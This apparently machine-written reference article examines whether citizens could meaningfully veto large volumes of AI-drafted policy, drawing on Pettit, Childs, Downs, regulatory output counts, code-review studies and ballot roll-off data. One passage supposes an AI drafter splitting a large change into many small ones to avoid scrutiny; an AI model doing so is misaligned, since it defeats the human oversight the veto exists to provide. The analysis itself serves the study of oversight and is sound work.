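# Ballot fatigue and citizen attention: can voters review a large volume of policy they have the power to veto?

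## What does it mean for citizens to hold a veto over policy?

A citizen veto is the power to stop policy without the power to write it. Switzerland already has one, called the optional referendum. If enough voters sign a petition, a law that parliament has passed goes to a popular vote, and voters can reject it. Some proposals for democracy with advanced AI would extend the veto much further. An AI system, called an AI drafter, would write policy proposals, and citizens or their representatives would accept or reject them.

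A veto is attractive because it would give citizens the last word on policy without requiring them to draft it, but they may not have enough attention to review everything put to them. Reformers and scholars of elections have worried for more than a century that people who face long lists of questions skip some, answer others with little thought, and stay home when votes are held too often. "Ballot fatigue" is the loose name for these problems. An AI drafter could make the lists much longer, and a veto would give citizens little control if nobody had time to use it well.

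### Authors and editors

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines democracy by the goal of empowering ordinary people, and he thinks most political scientists define it too narrowly, by competitive elections. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) points out that the word took on its purely electoral sense only in the mid-nineteenth century, and that the original Greek word referred to a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power. By his definition, a power to reject policies can be democratic even if the people who hold it don't write any policies themselves.

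Two decades earlier, *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) had described such a power by casting the people as editors of the laws that their representatives author. Authorial control is a say in what gets proposed and written, while editorial control is the power to contest and strike out what others wrote. Pettit ties each to a different kind of mistake. The first is a false negative, in which a government overlooks a policy that the public has good reason to want. Elections guard against this because candidates seeking votes look for such policies. The second is a false positive, in which a government adopts a policy that serves only a faction, either because a majority uses its numbers or because insiders hide what they are doing. Pettit argues that elections are a poor defence against false positives, and that people need a way to challenge a decision, with some prospect of success,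 on the ground that the reasons everyone accepts as relevant do not support it. He calls a democracy with both elections and this power to challenge contestatory as well as electoral.

Pettit compares citizens' control over policy to editors' control over a newspaper. Editors have interventional control when they reject or amend a piece. They also have inhibitory control over pieces they never touch, because writers who expect rejection or changes censor themselves. And when an editor lets an article through unchanged, she still shares responsibility for it, because she could have stopped it. Pettit calls this virtual control, and he attaches the condition that the government would have acted differently had people's views been different. An editor who never reads an article fails this condition, since it would have run whatever it contained. By the same reasoning, citizens' silence counts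 as control over a policy only if somebody would have noticed and objected had the policy been a bad one.

Pettit, though, calls government by referendum infeasible and hostile to deliberation. He would have objectors take their case to a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman, where they win by argument rather than by number of votes. He gives the example of a country that licenses and regulates brothels because the alternative is a criminal underworld with no protection for anyone. Many people asked to vote on this policy will reject it because they disapprove of prostitution. They may have paid full attention and still have rejected a policy that served them.

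Pettit also never expected citizens, in their role as editors, to read everything. Newspapers send their writers guidelines so that fewer bad pieces arrive. Similarly, he wants governments to lighten citizens' load through constitutional limits, consultation before a law passes, and independent bodies for decisions that tempt politicians to misbehave.

### When the author is an AI system

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers a government in which AI forms policy while humans keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals. Sætra thinks this might, in theory, improve participation and legitimacy as well as efficiency, provided that AI systems acquire the ability he assumes. Humans in his system set goals before AI forms policy, whereas a veto lets citizens reject a policy afterward. A government could use both, but neither replaces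 the other, because a citizen who has voted for cleaner rivers has not yet judged a long rule on what a tannery may discharge.

Part of the case for settling on a veto is that it seems to keep people involved with little loss of performance, because AI systems still do the laborious part. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that if AI systems become better than people at running regulatory programmes or distributing welfare benefits, keeping humans involved will reduce performance, and the law will have to protect their involvement against competitive pressure.

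*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept out of formal democratic decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws on Pettit to reject a system that would infer what people want from their words and decide in place of a vote. Citizens could not see how such a system had weighed their words, and they would lose the equal share in collective control that a ballot gives. A veto meets part of this objection, since people still vote and each vote counts once. But the drafter still controls the agenda. Citizens cannot use a veto to create a policy that nobody drafted, so Pettit's false negatives remain a problem however well the veto works.

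How much work a veto requires of citizens depends on how it is set up. In the most literal version, every citizen has to judge and vote on every draft. The way missing votes are counted then matters. If a draft stands unless a majority of all citizens rejects it, inattention favours the drafter. If a draft needs the support of a majority of all citizens, inattention blocks good and bad drafts alike.

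Under a second arrangement, a draft takes effect unless enough people object, in which case it goes to a vote. Most drafts would never reach a ballot. However, someone has to monitor the drafts, and the people who do will not be representative of the public. Pettit, following the economist Mancur Olson, notes that a few people who each stand to lose a lot organise more readily than many who each gain a little. A draft that costs every household a few dollars could take effect without objection, while a good one that hurts a single trade draws a petition within a week.

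The remaining possibility is for a smaller body to review drafts on everyone's behalf. Pettit recommends something close to this, James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, in which a random sample of perhaps three hundred people meet, gather information and discuss the issues before giving their opinions. Fishkin's samples only advise, but a legislature could give such a body the power to reject drafts. Attention would then be much less scarce, but everyone else would hold the veto only indirectly.

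All of these produce proposals that take or keep effect unless citizens reject them, or that citizens can reject in a vote. Such proposals can be called vetoable decisions. Only the first gives the whole electorate every proposal to review, and Americans have some experience with this.

### The long ballot

In the nineteenth century, American states and cities began to elect more of their officials, partly to stop politicians from giving the jobs to friends. The result was the long ballot, which asks each voter to decide many offices or questions at once. In the early 1900s, a reform movement set out to shorten it. In *Short-Ballot Principles*, Childs (1911) laid out the movement's doctrine that the public should elect only officers important enough to attract public scrutiny, and very few at one time.

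Richard Childs's favourite case was Ohio, which filled forty-seven offices on a single day. He describes a Cleveland reformer who spent weeks on a committee that investigated every candidate, but left his notes at home on election day, tried to vote from memory, and later found several mistakes on his ballot. Childs thought everyone else was "rubber-stamping, without scrutiny" the parties' lists. People who have to make forty-seven choices will let others make most of them. Childs called the outcome oligarchy and blamed the ballot. Working people could not spend weeks on unpaid study, and he thought them sensible not to try. He conceded that following a party list was better than voting at random, because a party had some reputation to lose.

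Childs wrote this book as a campaigner, and his evidence is mostly anecdote. He proposes one test, which is to check whether one party's candidates for clerk and treasurer win by nearly identical margins year after year. If they do, voters are probably not judging either candidate. But he gives no figures for this test, and he admits that he cannot say exactly how short a ballot must be. He also writes about choosing officials, which is a different task from judging a policy.

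He said less about policy, but what he said bears more directly on AI drafters. He thought making all of a state's laws by referendum was out of the question. Yet he approved of New York's decision to put a $101 million enlargement of the Erie Canal to the voters, because whole cities had a stake in it and the legislature did not know what people wanted. He thought choosing the engineer was different, because everybody wanted the work done well and telling a good engineer from a bad one took close investigation by a few people. Much of what an AI drafter would write, such as technical standards and amendments to earlier amendments, seems closer to choosing the engineer than to deciding whether to enlarge the canal.

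Childs argued that even a short ballot, one that listed only the coroner, would fail because the average person's stake in getting the better coroner is too small to warrant any effort. Philadelphia had 1,170 separate inspectors of election, who each worked one day, and the voters of one district elected a "Clarence Boyd" who did not exist.

### Ignorance and fatigue

Forty-six years later an economist turned the coroner problem into a theory. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumed that people gather information only as long as the expected return exceeds the cost. Suppose a voter will be better off by an amount B if the right side wins, and that the chance of her own vote deciding the matter is p. Studying the question, at a cost c in time and trouble, can pay only if

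p × B > c

Downs made the argument in words, but invented figures can illustrate it. If the wrong result would cost a voter $1,000 and her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a million, then voting correctly is worth a tenth of a cent to her. Even a minute of her time is worth more than that. Rational ignorance means staying uninformed because one vote is too unlikely to matter to justify the effort. Textbooks sometimes extend the term to people who do not vote at all, as OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* does. Everyone would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each person gets that benefit whether or not she contributes to it, so each leaves the studying to others.

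Downs was writing about the choice of a governing party. A single regulation usually matters less to a voter than who governs, so the incentive to study it should be even weaker. But he acknowledged that people pick up "free" information from conversation and the radio, and that some will study further because they enjoy it, expect a very close result, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. Any veto triggered by an objection relies heavily on people like these.

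Voters who individually know little can still choose well as a group. In some formal models, they almost certainly pick what the majority would want, because their small amounts of information add up over many votes. This depends on mistakes falling on both sides, so it fails if a campaign or a slanted summary pushes everyone's mistakes the same way.

People often treat rational ignorance and choice fatigue as the same thing. Choice fatigue is a change in how people decide, caused by the decisions they have just made. It predicts that a voter who handles the first question well will handle the same question worse if it comes fortieth, whereas rational ignorance predicts little study even when the ballot holds a single question. An experimenter can separate the two by shuffling the order of the questions. Shorter ballots and longer breaks would help tired voters, but would do little for people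 who had no reason to study the first item. A third problem is lack of time, which was most of Childs's complaint. Even a rested, conscientious voter with one free evening will spend less time on each draft if there are forty than if there are four.

### Measuring whether a veto works

To judge a veto one has to know what it stops and what it lets through. The yardstick in this reference, which is its own and not one that Pettit, Childs or Downs used, is discrimination:

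**Discrimination = (bad proposals vetoed ÷ all bad proposals) − (good proposals vetoed ÷ all good proposals)**

A perfect veto scores 100 percentage points. A score of zero means that citizens are equally likely to reject a good proposal and a bad one. A negative score means that they are more likely to reject a good proposal than a bad one, which a misleading campaign could cause. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 drafts, 100 bad and 900 good.

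| How citizens use the veto | Bad drafts vetoed | Good drafts vetoed | Share of all drafts vetoed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful review | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 11.5% | 70% − 5% = 65 points |
| Rubber stamp | 1 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 1% | 1% − 1% = 0 |
| Random veto | 30 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 30% | 30% − 30% = 0 |
| Blanket rejection | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | 100% − 100% = 0 |

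A rubber stamp is a veto that people almost never use, whatever the quality of the proposal. A random veto rejects good and bad proposals at about the same rate, so a lottery would work equally well. It can still look like vigorous democracy, because citizens in the example reject three hundred drafts. Blanket rejection stops every draft, good or bad.

Counting correct decisions would hide most of the difference between a rubber stamp and useful review. In the table, the rubber stamp gets 892 of 1,000 drafts right, because most drafts were good, while useful review gets 925. The veto rate alone is also misleading. If the drafter expects scrutiny and writes accordingly, citizens may reject almost nothing while still exercising what Pettit calls inhibitory control. To distinguish this from a rubber stamp, one needs to know whether citizens would veto a bad draft, which a trial could perhaps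 test by planting a few. Discrimination is an imperfect measure too, because it counts a trivial bad rule the same as a catastrophic one.

It also needs a standard for "bad" that is independent of the vote. If "bad" meant whatever citizens rejected, every veto would score 100 points. One reasonable standard is what voters would choose if they were informed, which a deliberative poll could estimate. This standard isn't neutral, because somebody has to select the information, and an informed majority may still want a policy that wrongs a minority. Pettit would count such a policy as a false positive however many people voted to keep it.

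## How much policy could an AI drafter produce, and how long would it take to read?

Governments already produce thousands of pieces of law a year without AI, and acts of parliament are a tiny part of the total. The UK Parliament passed about 25 public general acts in 2024. Most of the rest comes from ministers and agencies, who write detailed rules under powers that earlier acts gave them. An AI drafter would probably work mostly on these detailed rules.

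### Today's volume

US federal agencies published 2,441 final rules in 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Category Statistics*. That is the lowest count in a series that goes back to 1976. Agencies published 3,248 final rules in 2024 and 7,745 in 1980. They also published 1,498 proposed rules in 2025, but many of those will reappear as final rules, so adding the two figures would count some rules twice.

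Few of these rules have large effects. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, in *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats*, counts 44 economically significant rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. It also finds that documents in the Federal Register are getting longer, so fewer rules don't necessarily mean less to read. The 2025 Federal Register had 61,584 pages, including notices. That was the lowest total since 1992, according to Ballotpedia's *An overview of the rules, agency documents, and notices*, but still about 169 pages a day.

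The European Commission introduced 1,456 legal acts in 2025, the most in over a decade, according to osna.fm's *1,456 New Acts Spark Business Outcry*. The figure comes second-hand from a German metal-industry group that has an interest in a high number. Only 123 of the acts were directives or ordinary regulations. The other 1,333 were delegated and implementing acts, which fill in the details of earlier laws. Ovádek tracks the EU's legal database in *Legislative Output of the European Union* and also finds that most acts are of these two kinds. Totals also depend on which acts are counted. The official statistics in EUR-Lex's *Legal acts* leave out short-lived acts on the daily management of agriculture but include many decisions that bind only one country or company.

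The British equivalent is the statutory instrument. The National Archives counted 839 UK instruments in 2022, and another 953 from Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The UK count fell from 2,781 in 2014 to 652 in 2016. The National Archives gave no reason for the fall, which may partly reflect a change in what it counted.

Voters decide far fewer policy questions than government agencies do. The Swiss voted on twelve federal questions in 2024, and Californians voted on ten statewide propositions that November. US federal agencies finalized about ten rules per working day in 2025.

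### AI drafting so far

The US Department of Transportation has the best-documented plan to write rules with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department intended to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than a hundred employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He took a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that sets out an agency's planned rule, though one employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing.

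Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that producing a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. According to notes of the meeting, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. That work now takes months or years.

These are statements of intent. ProPublica found only one rule that the department had drafted with AI, a Federal Aviation Administration rule which it had not yet published. The department did not comment. It had called itself the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one of them attributed the claim to marketing. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

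The United Arab Emirates also announced a plan for AI-assisted legislation in 2025. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance that a councillor had written with ChatGPT, and the other councillors learned of this only after they had voted. The case suggests that people whose job is to review a text may not ask where it came from, though a single ordinance doesn't show how much policy an AI drafter could produce.

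### From drafts to proposals

At 20 minutes a draft, one employee working eight hours a day for 250 days could generate 6,000 drafts a year, four times as many as the rules all federal agencies proposed in 2025. But an agency can't simply publish them. The White House reviews significant rules. The agency usually has to invite and consider public comments, and it has to give reasons that will survive a lawsuit. Much of this work comes after Zerzan's 30 days.

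The department also has fewer people to do that work. It has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Donald Trump returned to the White House, including more than 100 lawyers. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (2026) describes the department's new requirements for making rules, effective from May 27, as the "procedural floor" for every future transportation rule. Faster drafting would help with only one stage of this long process, so unless the department relaxes the other stages, the number of finished rules should rise much less than the number of drafts.

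This reasoning applies only where a policy needs someone's approval. The UK Parliament's two procedures for statutory instruments show why. Under the affirmative procedure, an instrument needs Parliament's approval to take effect or to stay in force. Under the negative procedure, it becomes law when the minister signs it and stays law unless either House annuls it, usually within 40 days. Instruments under the negative procedure are vetoable decisions, with members of Parliament in the role of citizens.

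Ministers laid 459 statutory instruments before Parliament between November 2023 and May 2024, about 18 a week, according to Matthew England's *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24* (2024) for the Hansard Society, a research group that studies Parliament. Of these, 270 became law when signed, though Parliament could still annul them. The House of Commons debated motions to approve instruments six times in its main chamber and 154 times in committees of 16 to 18 members.

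Suppose an AI drafter tripled the number of both kinds of instrument. Parliament would have to hold three times as many approval debates or leave some instruments without approval, so its time would limit how much new law got through. The extra instruments under the negative procedure would need no debate and would all stand if nobody acted. A citizen veto would work the same way if drafts took effect unless enough people objected. Any limit on volume would then have to come from elsewhere, such as a monthly cap on the number of drafts the AI may submit.

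A government that wants less regulation might also add to the volume of policy, because repealing a rule usually requires issuing another. ProPublica describes a leaked presentation in which the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, partly by having AI draft the documents.

### The reading budget

Suppose an AI drafter produced no more than American agencies did in 2023, which was about 3,000 final rules. The hours H that one person would need to read a year's proposals are

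**H = N × w ÷ (60 × s)**

where N is the number of proposals, w the number of words in each, and s the number of words the person reads per minute. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies gives an average of 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. At that speed, 3,000 proposals of 5,000 words each take about 1,050 hours, which is more than half of a full-time working year.

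Both assumptions favour a short reading time. EU legal acts average 24.4 pages, according to the *EU Regulatory Quality Index* (2025) from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks. A 5,000-word act of that length would have only about 205 words a page. EPICENTER also estimates that a non-expert would need four to six hours of focused reading for a 30,000-word directive. That is 83 to 125 words a minute, roughly a third to a half of Brysbaert's average, and legal prose with sentences of nearly 39 words probably slows people down. Reading the same 3,000 proposals at those speeds would take between 2,000 and 3,000 hours.

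In a 2018 survey by the political scientist Eitan Hersh, about a third of Americans said they spent two hours or more a day on politics, mostly following the news. Two hours a day is 730 hours a year. At the faster reading speed, someone who spent all of that time on draft rules instead would get through about 70% of them, and someone with one spare hour a week would read about 150 drafts, or 5%.

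There are ways to shrink the task, and the formula gives their effect directly. The table uses 238 words a minute throughout.

| What each citizen reads in a year | Proposals | Words each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft in full | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,050 |
| A summary of every draft | 3,000 | 200 | 42 |
| Only the title of every draft | 3,000 | 81 | 17 |
| Significant rules in full | 318 | 5,000 | 111 |
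| Economically significant rules in full | 44 | 5,000 | 15 |

The figure of 318 is the average number of significant final rules per year under President Biden, from *Numbers of rules and page counts in the Federal Register* by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank critical of regulation. The 44 is the GW center's count for 2025. These rules are probably longer than average, so the last two rows are likely too low.

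A voter could read all 3,000 titles in 17 hours, but an 81-word title, even a readable one, may not tell them enough to decide. The formula also leaves out the time spent deciding. Five minutes per proposal would add 250 hours, and summaries would not reduce that. Every figure in the table also grows in proportion to N, so if an AI drafter produced 30,000 proposals a year, the titles alone would take 170 hours to read.

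Summarizing drafts and selecting which ones citizens review both save time by giving power to someone else. A citizen who reads only summaries can veto only what the summaries mention, so whoever writes them can hide a bad clause by leaving it out. If an official decides which drafts are significant, a drafter who wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to split one large change into twenty small ones. Letting the AI drafter do either job for its own drafts would make little sense.

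Even careful reading may not be enough. *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments*, an April 2026 report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments, covers the 2024–26 parliamentary session. The committee has 14 members, meets most weeks and has its own lawyers. It examined 1,324 instruments and drew Parliament's attention to 138, about one in ten. The most common grounds were poor drafting and failure to follow proper legislative practice. In 21 cases, the committee doubted that there was legal power to make the instrument. A citizen could read every word of those 21 without noticing a problem, because the fault lies in how the text relates to another law. The committee looks only for technical faults like these and does not assess whether the policy is a good idea.

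Only one of the 138 had needed Parliament's approval. This may be partly because departments routinely send drafts that do need approval to the committee's lawyers beforehand and fix the mistakes. An expert check before publication might similarly spare citizens much work, whatever form their veto took.

Sharing the reading would save each citizen far more time than shortening it. If a million citizens divided 3,000 drafts so that 300 people read each one, each citizen would read about one draft a year, which takes 21 minutes. They would have to trust one another's judgement on the other 2,999. Citizen panels are one way to organise this. Personal AI agents are another, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) suggests they could ease the burden of judging many proposals.

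### What reviewers did when AI raised output

Software companies have already faced a similar problem. Programmers submit proposed changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the changes are added. AI tools now write many of these changes, and people are still supposed to check them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By the end of the study period, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times,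 so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Given the increase in volume, this implies that roughly nine times as many changes received no human review. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues treat as the mark of substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. The share approved without comment stayed at about half, but of a much larger total. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, and silently approved about twice as many. Review by AI tools rose from 19% of pull requests to 84%.

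Reviewers gave AI-written work at least as much attention as other work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. So the fall in review seems to have come from the volume of work, which left less attention for each pull request. Similarly, a large number of AI drafts could weaken citizens' scrutiny of all policies, including those written by people.

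Evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, humans reviewed around 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few people may account for much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate dropped below 30%, though it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that a human made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

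There is some evidence that quality did not drop suddenly under the thinner review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a fault that nobody has looked for can take a long time to surface, and He and colleagues say that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They also had no independent list of good and bad changes, so discrimination between the two can't be calculated from their data. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, where developers chose when to start using it.

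Policy is harder to review than code in several ways. A company pays its code reviewers, who know the program and may have to fix it if it breaks. Citizens would review policy in their free time and, for the reasons Downs gave, would often not bother. Programmers can test a change before accepting it and can usually undo a bad one quickly, but a bad pension rule might take ten years to show its effects, and by then people will have retired relying on it. Programmers also mostly agree on whether a program works, while two citizens who understand a draft equally well may still disagree about whether it is bad.

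In other ways citizens are better placed than code reviewers. A written comment is a reasonable sign of a code reviewer's effort, but a voter can think hard about a proposal and then just tick a box. A voter who objects to a policy's aim also doesn't have to check every line. And a country has millions of possible readers, while the company had a few hundred, so it is enough for one person to notice a bad draft if that person can get the others to listen before the deadline.

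## How many voters skip questions on a long ballot?

Election returns can't show how hard people thought about a question, but they do show how many people left it blank. That share is the question's roll-off:

**Roll-off = (ballots cast − votes counted on the question) ÷ ballots cast**

The formula treats a ballot with both yes and no marked as blank. This makes little difference because few people mark both. YubaNet's *Nevada County's November 2026 General Election Results* (2026) gives separate counts of over-marked and blank ballots for four school and college board races in that Californian county. Each race had at most 8 over-marked ballots in the county and more than 1,500 blank ones.

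### California's long ballots

Californians faced fourteen statewide propositions in November 2026, the most in a decade. The legislature put five on the ballot and petitioners added the other nine, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). KSBY's *San Luis Obispo County ranks second in California for voter turnout* (2026) reports that the county's election workers processed a record 264,271 ballot cards, about two per voter.

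The Public Policy Institute of California polled 1,103 likely voters that September, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Nearly 80% said the ballot's length frustrated them, with agreement among Democrats, Republicans and independents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters deeply frustrated by length of November ballot*. Many also found it hard to tell from the wording what a proposition would do if it passed. Two of the propositions could cancel a third, which probably made this harder. Frustration is a poor measure of roll-off, though, because someone who works through all fourteen propositions may well end up more annoyed than someone who gives up after two.

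The California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026) page gives December 11 as the deadline for certified statewide results, so the latest long ballot with final counts is that of November 2024. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2024) puts the number of voters at 16,140,044. Ten propositions came after the candidates on their ballots. On Proposition 34, the California Secretary of State's *Official Declaration of the Vote Results on State Ballot Measures* (2024) shows 7,378,686 yes votes and 7,121,317 no votes. That leaves 1,640,041 voters who gave no valid answer, a roll-off of 10.2%. The same sum for other contests gives the following:

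| Contest, in ballot order | Votes counted | Roll-off |
|---|---|---|
| President | 15,865,475 | 1.7% |
| US Senate, full term | 15,348,846 | 4.9% |
| US Senate, rest of the current term | 15,041,688 | 6.8% |
| Proposition 2 (school bonds), first on the list | 15,028,232 | 6.9% |
| Proposition 6 (involuntary servitude in prisons) | 14,777,741 | 8.4% |
| Proposition 32 (minimum wage) | 15,155,929 | 6.1% |
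| Proposition 34 (health providers' drug revenues) | 14,500,003 | 10.2% |
| Proposition 36 (drug and theft sentences), last on the list | 15,063,908 | 6.7% |

Roll-off averaged 7.3% across the ten propositions, so the average voter answered more than nine of them. It was higher than in the presidential race, but it did not increase steadily down the list. Slightly fewer voters skipped the last proposition than the first, and the fewest skipped the minimum wage proposition, which was sixth.

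Statewide totals do not show whether the same people left all the blanks. Perhaps 6% of voters skipped every proposition, and so would have made no use of a veto, while nearly everyone else answered nearly everything. Or perhaps most voters skipped one question that puzzled them and answered most of the others, in which case they would have used a veto selectively.

Even a small roll-off can matter in a close vote. Proposition 34 passed by 257,369 votes, and more than six times that many people left it blank. It won votes from 45.7% of those who cast a ballot, so it would have failed if the law had required a majority of all ballots cast.

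The two Senate contests had the same two candidates, Adam Schiff and Steve Garvey, with the same party labels. One was for a six-year term and the other for the few weeks left of the current one. At least 307,158 people voted in the full-term contest and skipped the other. They can't have lacked information about the candidates, since they had just chosen between them. Some may have thought the second contest was a misprint, and others may not have cared who held the seat until January.

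California's earlier ballots also give little sign that roll-off rises in proportion to length. In 2016, the ballot had seventeen propositions, and 7.6% of voters skipped one about the proceeds from carryout bag sales, which is close to the 2024 average. In 2022, voters used California's version of the optional referendum to decide whether to keep a law against most flavoured tobacco products, and only 3.8% skipped the question. These are single questions from different elections, and tobacco is an easier subject than drug revenues.

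### Importance and ballot position

A 2025 study of Swiss federal votes tried to separate the importance of a question from its place on the ballot. It extends Downs's inequality to several questions at once. A voter pays the cost of turning out, such as the trip to the polling station, only once, but pays a separate cost I to form an opinion on each question. Once she has the ballot in front of her, she answers question j if

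p × B<sub>j</sub> ≥ I<sub>j</sub>

where p and B mean what they did for Downs, with a separate B for each question. Otherwise she leaves it blank, which the study calls selective abstention.

The data came from surveys conducted after each voting day between 1988 and 2016. Respondents said whether they had voted, which questions they had left blank, how important each question was to them from 0 to 10, and whether they had found it hard to decide. The researchers used these answers to estimate a net benefit for each person and question, which increased with the importance rating and decreased if the person had found it hard to decide.

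People who voted on days with several questions left 4.1% of the questions blank. When a question's net benefit was one standard deviation higher, the share of blanks was 3.3 percentage points lower. A one-standard-deviation move down the ballot raised the share by 1.1 points, about a third as much. Each place further down added 0.9 points.

The evidence is stronger for the smaller effect, that of question order, than for the effect of importance. Swiss rules largely fix the order by legal type and qualifying date, so the researchers could compare questions of the same type on the same voting day, whose order was close to random. Importance was not randomly assigned, and respondents rated it after the vote, when someone who had skipped a question might call it unimportant to justify skipping it. People also overstate their participation in such surveys, by 21.8 percentage points in the case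 of turnout. But official counts of blank votes show the same two patterns.

If roll-off rises by 0.9 points a place, as the Swiss estimate suggests, the tenth question on a list should have about 8 points more than the first. In California, the last proposition had 0.2 points less roll-off than the first. The Swiss estimate could still be right, because the last proposition, on crime, may have interested more people than school bonds did. Separating the effect of position from that of interest requires comparing the same proposition at different places on different ballots, as a study of San Diego County did. Applying the Swiss estimate to an AI drafter's output would be riskier. It implies 35 points more roll-off on the fortieth question than on the first, but Swiss voters never faced more than nine questions on one day.

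For questions in the lower half by net benefit, more people voted yes or no on days with several questions than on days with one. Some of them had presumably come to vote on something else and would otherwise have stayed home. A dull draft might therefore get more scrutiny next to an exciting one, even if many people skip it. The study found no clear gain of this kind for exciting questions.

Most drafts would probably be dull. If a question's importance affects whether voters skip it more than its position does, reordering the drafts would help only a little, and a voter with no interest in tannery discharge limits might skip a draft on them even at the top of the page.

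### Hard wording

Many voters read no description of a ballot measure except its title. Ballotpedia (2026) analysed the titles of that year's 164 statewide measures in the United States. The average title had 81 words and required 17 years of education, equivalent to the first year of graduate school. About 42% of American adults aged 25 to 54 have a bachelor's degree or higher (Homeland Security News Wire, *2026 Ballot Measures Are Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level, Report Finds*, 2026). State averages ranged from 10 years in Kentucky, Massachusetts and Tennessee to 33 in Colorado, where one title, on a right to hunt and fish, required 48 years.

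Nobody has 48 years of schooling, and the formula explains how such a score can arise. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

An 81-word title written as one sentence, with 1.6 syllables per word, has a reading grade level of about 35. Splitting the same words into four sentences lowers it to about 11. The second version would be easier to read, though perhaps not by 24 grade levels. Ballotpedia cautions that its scores measure only the structure of the language, not the complexity of the ideas or whether a title is accurate or fair. Under a law like the one in Arkansas, which since 2025 has required titles at an eighth-grade level or below, a title could use short sentences and still describe a policy that is hard to understand.

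Ballotpedia also says that academic research has linked more complex wording to more blanks, but neither it nor Homeland Security News Wire names the research. The most likely source is *Ballot Question Readability and Roll-Off* (2011), in which the political scientists Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey compared statewide ballot questions and found that more voters skipped questions with harder wording. But complicated policies tend to have complicated ballot titles, so voters may be skipping these questions because of the policy rather than the wording. An experiment that gave voters different wordings of the same question could separate the two effects.

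California's Proposition 34 suggests that a measure's subject itself affects how many voters skip it. Its official heading, "Restricts Spending of Prescription Drug Revenues by Certain Health Care Providers," is only eleven words long, but voters can't tell from it which providers are meant or why anyone would want to restrict them. The share of blanks was four percentage points lower for "Raises Minimum Wage," which needs no such explanation.

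### Missing party labels

Party labels let people vote for candidates they know nothing about, but California ballots don't show them for local offices. In the four Nevada County school and college board races of 2026, between 16% and 24% of voters left the contest blank, two to three times the average for the 2024 propositions. These offices usually come before the propositions on a California ballot, so the middle of the ballot can have more blanks than the end. Many voters also skip the yes-or-no votes on judges who have no opponent.

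A lack of competition may add to this. In Truckee, three candidates ran for three council seats, and voters left 46% of their available votes unused. That figure includes unused votes from people who chose only one or two candidates, so it doesn't measure roll-off, but it suggests that people saw little point in voting in a contest whose result they already knew.

Some American states offer a straight-party option, a single mark that casts a vote for every candidate of one party. It doesn't cover nonpartisan offices or ballot questions, and voters who use it skip those more often than other voters do. Researchers had attributed this to voters mistakenly thinking they had finished the whole ballot. Thornburg, Davis and Buell (2020) tested this explanation in *Understanding Nonpartisan Roll-off Among Straight Party Voters*, using cast vote records, which show every choice on each anonymous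 ballot.

They found that some voters made a mistake and others satisficed, meaning they settled for what seemed good enough, in this case a vote for the party and little else. Among straight-party voters who skipped nonpartisan contests, about half left every nonpartisan office blank, as you'd expect from people who thought they were done. But straight-party voters who had filled in at least one nonpartisan office, and so must have known that their party vote didn't cover everything, still skipped other nonpartisan offices more often than people who hadn't voted straight-party. The effect also grew with fatigue and shrank where campaigns spent more money, and neither should matter much to someone who has misread the instructions.

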